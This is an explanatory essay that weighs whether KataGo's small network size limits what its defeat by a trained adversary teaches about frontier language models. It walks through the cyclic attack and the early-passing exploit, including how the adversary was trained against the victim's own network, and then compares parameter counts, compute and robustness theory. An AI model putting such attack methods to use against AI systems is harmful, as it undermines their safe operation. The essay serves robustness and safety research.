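# Does the small size of Go and chess networks weaken their lesson for frontier language models?

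## The objection that game engines are too small to compare

Computer programs have played the board game Go at or above the level of the best professionals since 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. In 2022 researchers found that KataGo, a freely available program stronger than AlphaGo, loses to an odd strategy that a human amateur can learn. Many people who think about AI safety have drawn the lesson that a system can be far better than humans at a task and still fail badly against somebody who has looked for its weak points. This lesson would matter a good deal for frontier language models, the most capable systems that read and write text.

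One reason to resist the lesson is that Go programs run on small neural networks. Researchers usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training, and a frontier language model probably has thousands of times as many as KataGo. Chess networks are also small. Perhaps KataGo's failure shows only that a small network can't get everything right, and a much larger one would not fail like this.

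The dispute is about robustness, which is how well a system performs on the worst inputs an opponent can find, rather than on the inputs it typically receives. KataGo's typical performance is superb, but its robustness turned out to be poor. Understanding how its size might have contributed requires a rough idea of how the program works.

### How KataGo chooses a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, which has 19 lines by 19 in the full-size game. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group. A player captures and removes an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Losing one very large group therefore usually settles the game.

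KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search, as *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes in detail. The network takes in a position and gives two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). The search examines possible continuations before the program chooses a move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes the network as proposing and evaluating moves and the search as selecting among them.

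The search grows a tree of future positions one at a time. It starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree, and at each of KataGo's own turns it follows the move *c* with the highest total of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of all the positions examined beyond move *c*, and P(c) is the probability the policy gave that move. N counts the positions examined beyond the present point in the tree, n(c) counts those beyond *c*, and α is a constant, which Wu set at 1.1. The first term is larger for moves that have looked good. The second is larger for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has hardly examined, and it shrinks as n(c) grows. At the opponent's turns, the search reverses the rule and follows the replies that look worst for KataGo. Once the search reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the search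 updates the averages above it. Each such step is a visit. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

The search therefore relies on the network's estimates throughout. If those estimates are wrong for a whole class of positions, V(c) is an average of wrong estimates, and it stays wrong until the search goes deep enough to reach the disaster.

KataGo's network learns from self-play, meaning games the program plays against itself. Training pushes the policy towards the moves the search chose and the value towards the result of the game. The network therefore trains on the kinds of position that come up in those games.

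### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional with no search and is superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move. Go is also adversarial, so years of self-play should already have exposed and fixed any weakness that was easy to find.

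Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the victim. The adversary can make only legal moves. It learns much as KataGo does, except that it trains by playing against the victim instead of itself, and when its search looks ahead, it takes the victim's replies from the victim's own network. An attacker therefore needs to be able to run a copy of the victim on chosen positions, but doesn't need to read its parameters.

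An adversary network that starts from random numbers would lose every game to a superhuman opponent and learn very little, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. The adversary first played an early, weak KataGo network without search. When it was winning more than half its games (later, three quarters), they moved it on to a stronger opponent. In the last of the 28 stages, it played the strongest network they targeted, which searched with 131,072 visits per move.

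The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. They blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and repeated the training. The second adversary learned the cyclic attack, in which KataGo loses a large ring-shaped group that its network has scored as safe.

They describe one such game, in which the adversary plays white and a KataGo searching 1,600 visits plays black. White opens so poorly that KataGo's estimate of its own chances passes 90% before move 10. At move 20 white starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, which any normal player would consider dead, and black surrounds it. From move 74 white uses these "dead" stones as the inner wall of a trap, and over the next hundred moves or so it slowly encloses the black stones around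 them, which by now form a loop. Until move 189 black could save the loop with a move that someone with a few months' experience might well find. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after that the stones cannot be saved. In games of this kind the victim's estimate of its chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses very late, often a single move before the capture.

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary. Even at ten million visits, it lost 72% of 50 games. The results are seldom close. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight of the games at ten million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

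The adversary's success comes from neither skill at Go nor size. A novice among the researchers beat it, and it earned roughly a beginner's rank over some 2,300 games on a public server. Its network has 6 layers of computation (blocks, in KataGo's terminology), while the victim's has 40, and the adversary uses about a fiftieth of the arithmetic to evaluate a position. The adversary's training compute, the total arithmetic spent on training, was about 14% of the victim's.

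A person can also carry out the strategy without a computer. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) stress in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that humans can understand it, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it from the game records. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo bot on the same server, and later won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat anyone. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a different Go program, in the same way, so the weakness is hard to dismiss as an accident of one network.

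KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, which meant training the model on attacks found against it so that it would learn to resist them. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began in positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The existing adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against a newly hardened network, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly altered version of the same attack. Further rounds of attack and defence have followed.

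### The case from size, and the replies to it

Wang and colleagues conclude that better capabilities are not enough for robustness, which will take separate work. The size objection is that this conclusion may not apply to frontier language models, which are much larger than Go and chess networks.

In the most definite version of the objection, from 2023, weaknesses in KataGo were to be expected because game-playing networks have always had them. In this version, the existing Go and chess networks have about 0.1 billion parameters, but a theoretical result called the isoperimetry argument implies that a network needs many more parameters to be robust than to be merely accurate. If Go is about as hard as ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and robustness on ImageNet would take something like 100 billion parameters, then the Go networks are a thousand times too small to be robust.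 Both suppositions are rough guesses and are presented as such. The 0.1 billion figure is also rough, and another version of the argument uses about 0.01 billion for KataGo.

Researchers have proposed one defence after another for image recognition, and others have broken most of them within a year or two. People usually conclude that robustness is hard. Someone who raises the size objection can argue instead that robustness is impossible in small networks, whatever the method, and that these failures are no evidence about large ones. That is a fair point, but it hardly gives us reason to think large networks are more robust.

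A match in Seoul in the summer of 2026 revived the comparison. 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, lost the first game to KataGo and won the next two. Shin had a two-stone handicap, which Lantz, in *Go Lives*, likens to one extra move at the start. He does not seem to have used the cyclic attack. Some people puzzled by the result pointed to KataGo's size. Its largest network files are under a gigabyte, while the largest language models of 2026 may have around a trillion active parameters (the ones a model uses for any one piece of text) and ten times that in total. On this view, the surprise is KataGo's strength. These language model figures are guesses, however, and others guess lower. The blogger Sean Goedecke supposes a couple of trillion parameters in total, with about a tenth of them active, which would make the gap in active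 parameters some five times smaller.

Adam Gleave, who managed the original project, came to the opposite view. Gleave already thought that weaknesses like this probably existed, but also knew of work showing that image classifiers became harder to fool when trained on more data. After the Go experiments, Gleave expected scale to improve robustness less than Gleave had previously thought.

How much the KataGo result should persuade others depends on what they mean by scale. KataGo's strength comes from enormous amounts of self-play and from search, as well as from its network, and the experiment leaves little doubt that a system can be strong in this way and still have a gross weakness. This counts against the hope that robustness comes automatically with capability. But someone who expects larger networks to be more robust can accept all of this, because every network that Wang and colleagues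 attacked was far smaller than a language model. Their experiment varied the victim's playing strength far more than its size.

A different reply is that parameter counts mean little across domains. A Go network only has to handle Go, whereas a language model's parameters have to cover law, cookery, programming and much else. In weather forecasting, networks with around 100 million parameters can outperform the best physics-based models, and nobody concludes that they are too small for the task. If a task needs few parameters, a small network may have plenty to spare. I think this is a good reply to the bare ratio between KataGo's size and a language model's, but it does not fully answer the 2023 version of the objection, which compares the size of a Go network with what Go itself would require. That version depends on how large a network Go requires, and the only available estimate is borrowed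 from image recognition.

Image classifiers provide some evidence for the same reply. Those trained on more data hold up better when conditions change naturally, such as when the photographs come from a new source. But against deliberately constructed inputs, more data has helped much less than adversarial training. If a larger model behaves roughly like one trained on more data, as one might expect, then we shouldn't expect size alone to protect against such inputs. That comparison is open to question, though, because it assumes much of what people who expect size to help would deny.

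The original experiments offer evidence on whether KataGo failed because its network was too small. In the games it lost to the early-passing trick, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, when its true chance was about 1%. The adversary, with a far smaller network, estimated its own chance at 98.6% in positions where it went on to win 98.8% of the time. A small network can therefore evaluate these positions accurately once it has trained on them. Size could still matter, because the adversary had learned little else about Go, and it may be hard to fit this knowledge into a network alongside everything KataGo has learned. But the finding makes the training data a serious alternative to size as an explanation. A contributor to *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* is more than 70% confident in an explanation of that kind, in which the network's design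 and the rarity of ring-shaped groups in its training games both contributed to the failure.

### Three claims in one

The objection is easier to assess once it is taken apart, since it needs all of the following to be true:

1. Frontier language models are larger than Go networks in the sense that matters for robustness, and not just in their raw number of parameters.
2. Robustness rises with size.
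3. It rises enough to remove the failures, and not only to make them dearer to find.

People who argue about the objection often treat the second claim as if it established the third. Suppose that a model ten times larger takes ten times as much computation to attack. Robustness has then risen with size, but anyone with enough computation can still exploit the model. Whether that increase is reassuring depends on who the attackers are and how much computation they have, which is a separate question from whether a weakness exists.

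In the Go experiments, attacks came to require more compute but still worked, though the increase came from patching, not size. The early-passing trick took 0.13% as much compute to find as its victim took to train. With that trick blocked, the cyclic attack took 14%, about a hundred times as much, and Gleave has said that the team considered cancelling the run before the adversary suddenly began to win. After adversarial training, Wang and colleagues needed more compute for each point of win rate than they had against the unhardened networks. They think it plausible that much more of the same training would raise the compute needed so far that exploiting KataGo would become impractical. These figures cover only the discovery of an attack, however, and once the adversary had found the cyclic attack, Pelrine could learn it by studying the games.

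## How large the gap is

Language models have more parameters than Go networks by any count, but for KataGo's main networks the ratio ranges from about 30 to nearly 400,000, depending on which models and parameters one compares. For the size objection to hold, Go networks must also be small for Go, and comparing them with models built for a different task can't show whether they are.

### Counting the parameters of a Go network

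KataGo's developers name networks after their dimensions. The network Wang and colleagues attacked, b40c256, has 40 blocks and 256 channels. The channels are the numbers the network keeps for each point of the board, and each block updates them in turn. Wu (2019) describes the same layout for the original KataGo.

Most of the parameters in a standard block belong to two convolutions. A 3×3 convolution works out *c* new numbers for a point from the *c* old numbers at that point and at each of its eight neighbours, which takes 9 × *c* × *c* parameters. It reuses the same parameters at every point of the board. A network with *b* blocks of two convolutions each therefore has roughly

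18 · b · c²

parameters. This gives 47 million for Wang and colleagues' victim and 1 million for their adversary (6 blocks, 96 channels). The larger b60c320 network, which KataGo's volunteers began using for self-play in January 2022, has 111 million.

The formula ignores the input and output layers and some variation between blocks, but these have little effect on the total. *Datasetv4 Scaling Laws* (2026), an experiment report on the researcher Eric Jang's website, apparently written by an AI agent, lists 963.7 million parameters for a Go network with 27 blocks and 1,408 channels. The formula gives 963.5 million.

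In 2023 KataGo's main training run moved to a block that halves the number of channels, applies its convolutions at the reduced width and then restores the full width. According to the code of miniosl, a library for shogi (Japanese chess) that borrows this block, the block has four 3×3 convolutions in place of two. If the full width is c channels, the four half-width convolutions have 9c² parameters and the two width conversions have another c², for a total of 10c² per block. The b18 networks (18 blocks, 384 channels) therefore have 27 million parameters and the b28 networks (28 blocks, 512 channels) have 73 million.

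In April 2026 KataGo's developers added a much larger network of this kind from outside contributors. It has 40 blocks, 768 channels and about 236 million parameters. At four bytes each, the parameters would take up 0.94 gigabytes, which is consistent with KataGo's largest files being just under a gigabyte.

The strongest network on KataGo's site is now a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 11 blocks and 768 channels. A standard transformer block with c channels has 12c² parameters, so this network would have about 78 million. That figure is a rough guess because KataGo's version may well differ from the standard design.

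The 2023 version of the objection assumed 0.1 billion parameters, which is about right for a 60-block network but twice the size of the network Wang and colleagues attacked. The figure of 0.01 billion is too low for any recent main network. The main victim networks in the attack experiments, including those in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, have from about 27 million to 111 million parameters, so the largest is only about four times the size of the smallest.

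Chess networks are similar in size. Google DeepMind's 2024 chess transformer, which plays at grandmaster level without search, has 270 million parameters. Developers of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero described a transformer with about 240 million the same year. The main evaluation network in Stockfish 17, another chess program, has about 70 million. Nearly all of these are in the first layer, where each piece on the board activates its own small set, so Stockfish uses well under 1% of them in any one position.

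### Setting them against language models

When a language model's active and total parameters differ, it is usually because the model uses a design called a mixture of experts. A transformer block normally contains one large feed-forward layer. Raschka explains that a mixture-of-experts model replaces this layer with several, called experts. The model sends each piece of text through only a few experts, so its total parameters can grow much faster than its active ones.

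Laguna S 2.1, an open-weight model from 2026, has 118 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, according to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*. The largest models are much larger, and for those we have to rely on the guess of a trillion active parameters. The table shows how many times larger each language model is than each Go network.

| Go network | Parameters | Laguna, active | Laguna, total | Largest models, active (a guess) |
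|---|---|---|---|---|
| b18, 384 channels | 27 million | 300 | 4,400 | 38,000 |
| b40, 256 channels (Wang and colleagues' victim) | 47 million | 170 | 2,500 | 21,000 |
| b28, 512 channels | 73 million | 110 | 1,600 | 14,000 |
| b60, 320 channels | 111 million | 70 | 1,100 | 9,000 |
| b40, 768 channels (2026) | 236 million | 34 | 500 | 4,200 |

If the largest models have ten trillion parameters in total, they are about 200,000 times as large as Wang and colleagues' victim network and about 370,000 times as large as the b18 networks. With Goedecke's lower guess, the ratios in the last column would be a fifth as large. "Thousands of times" is a fair summary for frontier models, but it depends on guesses about their size.

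It is not obvious whether active or total parameters are the better measure. The total seems more relevant if the worry is that a small network can't store the right response to every unusual input, since an expert that is idle on one input can still hold what the model needs for another. But if the worry is that a small network can't do enough computation on a single input, the active count is the closer measure.

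The gap looks very different again when measured in arithmetic. A convolution applies each of its parameters at all 361 points of the board, whereas a language model uses each active parameter about once per token (a word or part of a word). The 47-million-parameter victim therefore needs about 17 billion multiplications to evaluate one position, roughly twice what Laguna needs for a token. A model with a trillion active parameters needs about 60 times as many per token as the victim needs per position, before counting KataGo's search. This does little to answer the objection, because reusing a parameter 361 times adds computation without giving the network more adjustable numbers with which to fit the right answers.

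### Training compute

The networks are much closer in training compute. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* puts the 2022 victim at 21,681 GPU-days on the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and the strongest b18 network of May 2024 at 41,511. The figure for the 2022 victim is higher than Wang and colleagues' earlier estimate of a little over 15,000 because it allows for the deeper search that KataGo's volunteers used when generating training games. With the higher figure, the original cyclic adversary used about 10% as much training compute as its victim, rather than 14%.

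A V100 GPU can do at most about 125 trillion operations per second. Assuming KataGo achieved a third of that, the 2022 victim took around 8 × 10²² operations to train and the 2024 network around 1.5 × 10²³. A published estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go entirely from self-play, is about 3 × 10²³. OpenAI used almost the same amount of compute to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. AlphaGo Zero's largest network had about 47 million parameters, nearly 4,000 times fewer.

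More recent language models have used much more training compute than the Go networks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is only about 22 times the figure for the 2024 KataGo network, although DeepSeek-V3 has 25,000 times as many parameters in total. For Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, over 3,000 times KataGo's figure. The largest training runs have probably grown since, so the gap at the frontier is in the thousands for training compute as well as for parameters.

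Go programs can use so much compute with so few parameters because most of that compute goes into producing training data. In KataGo's public run, each move that the policy learns to imitate comes from a search of 1,500 to 2,000 visits, which improves the training examples without enlarging the network.

The number of operations used in training is also an imperfect measure of what the training achieved. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang said KataGo cut the compute needed to train a really strong Go program from scratch 40-fold. An early version of KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program, after 513 GPU-days of training, about a fortieth of what the 2022 victim received.

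### Parameters and playing strength

The number of parameters doesn't predict the strength of Go programs very well, at least across designs, which suggests that a shortage of parameters isn't the main thing holding them back. KataGo's *Releases* describes the first b18 network as about as strong as the 60-block networks and faster on many machines, though it has a quarter of the parameters. With equal computation per move, later b18 networks beat the best 60-block ones. In an older forum thread, *KataGo V1.3*, KataGo's developer called a 30-block and a 40-block network "very similar" although the 30-block one had more parameters (55 million against 47 million, by the formula).

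Within one design, size helps. When the first b28 network appeared in 2024, the developers expected the series to beat the b18 networks with equal thinking time, even though b28 networks run more slowly. But they judge the new transformers stronger and more efficient than every earlier model. If the estimate of 78 million parameters is roughly right, the best transformer has about a third as many as the largest convolutional network.

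The public ratings need careful interpretation because they compare networks at equal visits, which gives a large, slow network more total computation. The developers estimate that doubling a network's speed adds 150 to 250 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 76%.

One of KataGo's *Extra Networks* has 24 blocks and 64 channels, or about 1.8 million parameters, and may compete with older 15-block networks several times its size. But the developers warn that it might be fragile, playing poor moves when behind or in unfamiliar situations. They suspect this is because its trainer optimised it for beating superhuman opponents head to head. If so, a larger network trained that way might be fragile too, and the example would be weaker support for the objection that small networks are a poor guide to large ones.

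Another of these networks has only 6 blocks, and its small size does limit it. Each 3×3 convolution carries information one point further across the board, so the network's twelve convolutions can't connect one side of a 19-line board with the other. The developers expect such a network to be unusually weak when very large groups are at stake, as they are in the cyclic attack. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked doesn't have this limitation, because its 80 successive convolutions are enough to cross the board four times.

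### Whether Go networks are small for Go

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) provides the best evidence that leading game-playing networks are too small, at least for the compute their developers devoted to them.

They trained programs of many sizes on two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago, using the algorithm of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. They then played the programs against each other and gave each a strength γ, defined so that a player with strength γ₁ scores γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂) on average against a player with strength γ₂. With ample training, strength grew with the number of parameters N as

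γ ∝ N^0.88

When they instead fixed the training compute C and chose the best network size for it, strength grew as

γ ∝ C^0.55

Both power laws hold at the best network size N, so N^0.88 must be proportional to C^0.55, where C is training compute. The best size therefore grows roughly as C^0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times as large.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fall well below this curve. If the curve applies to Go, DeepMind could have trained a stronger player with the same compute by using a network up to a hundred times larger, which for AlphaGo Zero would mean up to about 5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues' victim has the same dimensions as AlphaGo Zero and, by the rough conversion above, used about a quarter of the training compute, so roughly the same would apply to it.

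Extending the curve to DeepMind's networks is a long extrapolation, because the networks that Neumann and Gros trained had at most a few hundred thousand parameters and no convolutions, and their games have far fewer possible positions than Go. Neumann and Gros raise most of these doubts themselves. They also point to one independent sign that the DeepMind networks were too small. Both improved very little late in training, whereas the best use of a fixed compute budget would have been to train a larger network and stop well before that point. They also give a good reason for choosing a small network anyway, which is that it takes less compute to run and so leaves more time for search.

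KataGo also plainly had enough data for a larger network, although Go positions are only loosely comparable to tokens. *Datasetv4 Scaling Laws* cites a common rule that language models should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. KataGo's b18 network of May 2024 had a training history of 4.3 billion positions, or about 160 per parameter.

Extra parameters achieve little without enough data. The same report describes four networks, from 8 million to 964 million parameters, trained on a fixed set of 6.6 million Go positions. All four reached nearly the same lowest error on positions held back from training, though the largest needed 67 times as much compute as the smallest to do so. The larger networks predicted the winner with 60% to 64% accuracy, against 54% for the smallest, but otherwise they mostly memorised the training set. KataGo's public run has produced about 800 times as many positions,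 so this result is weak evidence about whether KataGo would benefit from a larger network.

Even ample self-play doesn't guarantee that a larger network plays better. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) extended the work to Oware and Checkers, where strength rose with size up to a point and then fell. In Oware, the largest networks judged endings better than smaller networks did but openings worse, and the largest network at first learned the openings and later partly forgot them. Neumann and Gros connect this pattern to the gradual removal of pieces from the board, which makes play converge on a small set of common endings. Go and chess don't converge in this way, so there is no particular reason to expect the same decline in KataGo.

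These results make it plausible that Go networks are too small, in the sense that a larger network would have won more games against ordinary opponents for the same training compute. That supports the objection. But Neumann and Gros did not test their players against an adversary trained to beat them, and a network could be too small for maximum strength yet large enough to learn that ring-shaped groups can die.

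Work on Connect Four also gives some support to the opposing reply, that Go is far narrower than language. The largest networks in that work came within ten Elo points of a perfect player with no more than a few hundred thousand parameters, so a network that is tiny by modern standards can be nearly as large as its game requires. Nobody knows how many parameters near-perfect Go would require, but KataGo has kept improving with larger networks, which suggests that 27 million is too few.

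The 2023 version of the objection takes its threshold for robustness, 100 billion parameters, from image recognition. By that threshold, Wang and colleagues' victim network was about 2,000 times too small, and the largest KataGo network of 2026 is still about 400 times too small. But a language model also has to be large enough for its own task. Laguna's 118 billion parameters would only just be enough for a task as hard as ImageNet, and a ten-trillion-parameter model would have a hundred times as many as required. Language is surely much harder than classifying photographs. If it needs more than a hundred times the capacity, then even the largest models of 2026, though far larger than KataGo, are too small to be robust by the objection's own standard.

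## What theory says about size and robustness

The threshold of 100 billion parameters comes from a theorem about smooth functions that two mathematicians proved in 2021. The theorem is the best theoretical support for the size objection, but that support looks weaker when one plugs in figures for Go networks and language models.

### The law of robustness

The theorem appears in Bubeck and Sellke (2021), *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It treats a network as a function f that turns an input, a list of d numbers, into a single number between −1 and 1. The function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

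|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. It measures how steep the function is at its steepest. If L is 10, moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.1. If L is very large, there may be places where a tiny change to the input changes the answer completely, and an attacker can look for them. The standard attack on an image classifier is of this kind, a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice.

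Suppose the network has p parameters and trains on n examples whose labels are partly random. The noise level σ² is the average variance of a label once the input is known. If the network's average squared error on its training examples is σ² − ε or lower, then with high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

The law applies only to networks whose training error is below σ², which means they have learned some of the randomness in their training examples. About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but a network that small has a Lipschitz constant at least on the order of √d. A smoother network, with a Lipschitz constant of about 1, requires about nd parameters, or d times as many.

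The proof depends on an assumption about the inputs called isoperimetry. For every function with Lipschitz constant L, and every t,

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−dt² / 2cL²)

where c is a constant. In words, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, and more so as d grows. This holds for the high-dimensional bell curve and for points spread evenly over a sphere. Bubeck and Sellke also allow mixtures of such distributions, so the data can fall into clusters.

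The argument is short in the simplest case, where every label is +1 or −1 at random and the network must match them all:

1. Take a single function with Lipschitz constant L. Its average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1. By isoperimetry, the chance that it outputs +1 on a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n examples have that label. The chance that the function gets all of them right is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²), again ignoring constants.
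3. Training can choose among many functions. If there are N of them, the chance that at least one fits is at most N · exp(−nd/L²).
4. With p parameters of limited size, a network can represent about e^p functions that differ noticeably, so the chance is at most exp(p − nd/L²). This is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

Step 4 also helps determine which parameters to count. Bubeck and Sellke count a shared parameter once, however many times the network uses it, so reusing parameters across board positions does not raise a Go network's count. For a mixture-of-experts model, total size matters more than active size, because inactive experts also add to N.

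The law needs some limit on the size of the parameters, since a single number with enough digits could encode any function. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with parameters of unlimited size that breaks the law. Shmalo (2026) showed in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that the law holds for two-layer networks without such a limit, up to a logarithmic factor. Training a large network and compressing it into a small one doesn't avoid the law unless the large network is exponentially large.

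### From theorem to image datasets

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. In those experiments, other researchers had trained networks of several sizes to resist attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at around 3 million.

Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, but images of digits vary in far fewer ways, so the relevant d is a smaller "effective dimension". Bubeck and Sellke take it to be between 15 and 150, which puts nd at 1 to 10 million. This range is closer to the experimental results than the old rule of one parameter per example.

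"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" applies its law to ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each. If the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000, as the paper assumes, the law requires 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that people had trained to be robust on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion. The paper suggests that their small size was perhaps the only reason robust ImageNet models did not exist yet.

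Bubeck and Sellke call this discussion "highly speculative", and the ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the guess about dimension. They mention a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With that estimate, nd is about 560 million, and the networks of 2021 were already large enough. One reason they give for not relying on the lower number is that data packed into a small region can behave as if its dimension were higher. Still, the threshold in the 2023 version of the size objection is the top of a range, and it could easily be a hundred times too high.

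### Putting in the numbers for Go

The 2023 objection used a figure from ImageNet, but one can apply the law to KataGo directly. The 2022 network that Wang and colleagues attacked trained on about 2.9 billion positions. If d is 361, the number of points on the board, nd is about 10¹², which is ten times the ImageNet figure and some 20,000 times the size of the network. On the face of it, this strengthens the objection.

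The same calculation has to be done for language models, though. The example here is a model with a trillion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens. Nobody knows the right d for text, so d stays at 361 for comparison.

| | KataGo's 2022 network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (p) | 47 million | 1 trillion |
| Training examples (n) | 2.9 billion | 18 trillion |
| Parameters needed for smoothness (nd) | 1.0 × 10¹² | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ |
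| Shortfall (nd/p) | 22,000 times | 6,500 times |
| Implied order of the Lipschitz constant, √(nd/p) | 150 | 80 |
| Examples per parameter (n/p) | 62 | 18 |

The language model has about 21,000 times as many parameters as KataGo's network, but its shortfall is only 3.4 times smaller because it also trained on about 6,000 times as many examples. The language model would be below the threshold for any choice of d, since it has fewer parameters than examples. With ten trillion parameters and the same data, it would still fall short by a factor of 650.

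In the law, size matters only in relation to the amount of training data. Developers who follow the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter keep nd/p at 20d however large their models become, so the law gives no reason to expect larger models to be smoother. DeepSeek-V3 had about 22 tokens per parameter. The input to a language model is thousands of words long, and it would be surprising if it varied in fewer ways than a Go board. The right d for text is therefore probably not much smaller than for Go, as it would have to be for the law to favor language models.

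These figures show proportions and are not predictions. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) works out the constants that the usual statement of the law omits, without optimizing them. They introduce a factor of 1/512, which reduces KataGo's figure from 150 to about 0.3, so the proven bound places no useful limit on KataGo's network or on the language model.

### Smoothness and the cyclic attack

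A Lipschitz constant near 1 might suit an image classifier, because changing a few pixels shouldn't change the label from cat to dog. It may suit a Go network less well, because a single stone often decides the game.

Suppose we write each point of the board as 0 if empty, 1/19 if it holds a black stone and −1/19 if it holds a white stone. A full board then has length 1, which is roughly the scale Bubeck and Sellke use, and adding a stone moves the input by 1/19. In the game against KataGo described earlier, one black stone would have saved the loop and won the game. A correct evaluation therefore changes by 2, from −1 to 1, over a distance of 1/19, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 38.

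A perfect judge of Go positions would therefore fail the smoothness condition behind the nd threshold. If we require only that a network be no steeper than that perfect judge, the law requires nd/38² parameters, or about 730 million. KataGo's 2022 network is then about 15 times too small rather than 22,000 times, and the constants are so uncertain that a factor of 15 means little.

KataGo's error in the cyclic attack also differs in kind from the one the law describes. A network with a large Lipschitz constant can react too strongly to a tiny change, whereas KataGo reacts too little to a large change that matters. Its estimate of its chances hardly changes as white encloses the loop over dozens of moves. A smoother function would, if anything, respond even less. The positions are also far from those in ordinary games, so they are not small alterations of positions KataGo already evaluates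 correctly.

The law could still be relevant in a looser way. A network with too few parameters may have to use crude rules that work for most positions, and such rules could fail both on tiny changes to the input and on strange positions. This is a plausible but separate hypothesis, which Bubeck and Sellke's proof does not support.

### What the law leaves open

Even for robustness to small changes in the input, the law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough for some smooth function to fit the data. Their example function stores every training example, puts a smooth bump around each one with the right label at the centre, and outputs zero everywhere else. A Go program built like this would satisfy the law but output zero for any new position outside these bumps.

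Training may not find a smooth function. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simple kinds of network. One becomes robust once it has about nd parameters, as the law would suggest, but the other, in which most of the parameters stay at random values, remains easy to fool at every size.

The law also applies only if a network's error falls below the noise level by a given margin. Go data are noisy because the result of a self-play game from a given position is partly chance. To get below that noise, KataGo would have to memorise the results of particular games, and with 62 positions for every parameter, it may not have room to memorise many. Peter proves that a network with too few parameters for its data cannot get below the noise level by that margin, but the constants are again too large to settle the matter for KataGo. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law does not apply if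 training stops once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments in which stopping early helped robustness.

In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) extend the law to classifiers, whose outputs jump from one category to another and so have no useful Lipschitz constant. They measure the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the classifier puts in a different category, and again find that keeping this distance large while fitting the data takes about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two sets of small images, wider networks had larger distances. They add that their version suits transformers, the networks used in most language models, which in general have no finite Lipschitz constant.

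But they also describe modern language models as having more than enough capacity to fit their training data almost perfectly. This is hard to reconcile with a model trained on 18 tokens per parameter. Language models do memorise some passages word for word, so their training error may be below the noise level on part of their data and above it on the rest.

The original theorem also requires the examples to be independent, and they are not. Neighbouring positions in a Go game are nearly identical, and so are overlapping stretches of text. Peter shows that the law still holds under some kinds of dependence, as long as the process producing the data does not change over time. KataGo's self-play does change, because the program improves as it trains.

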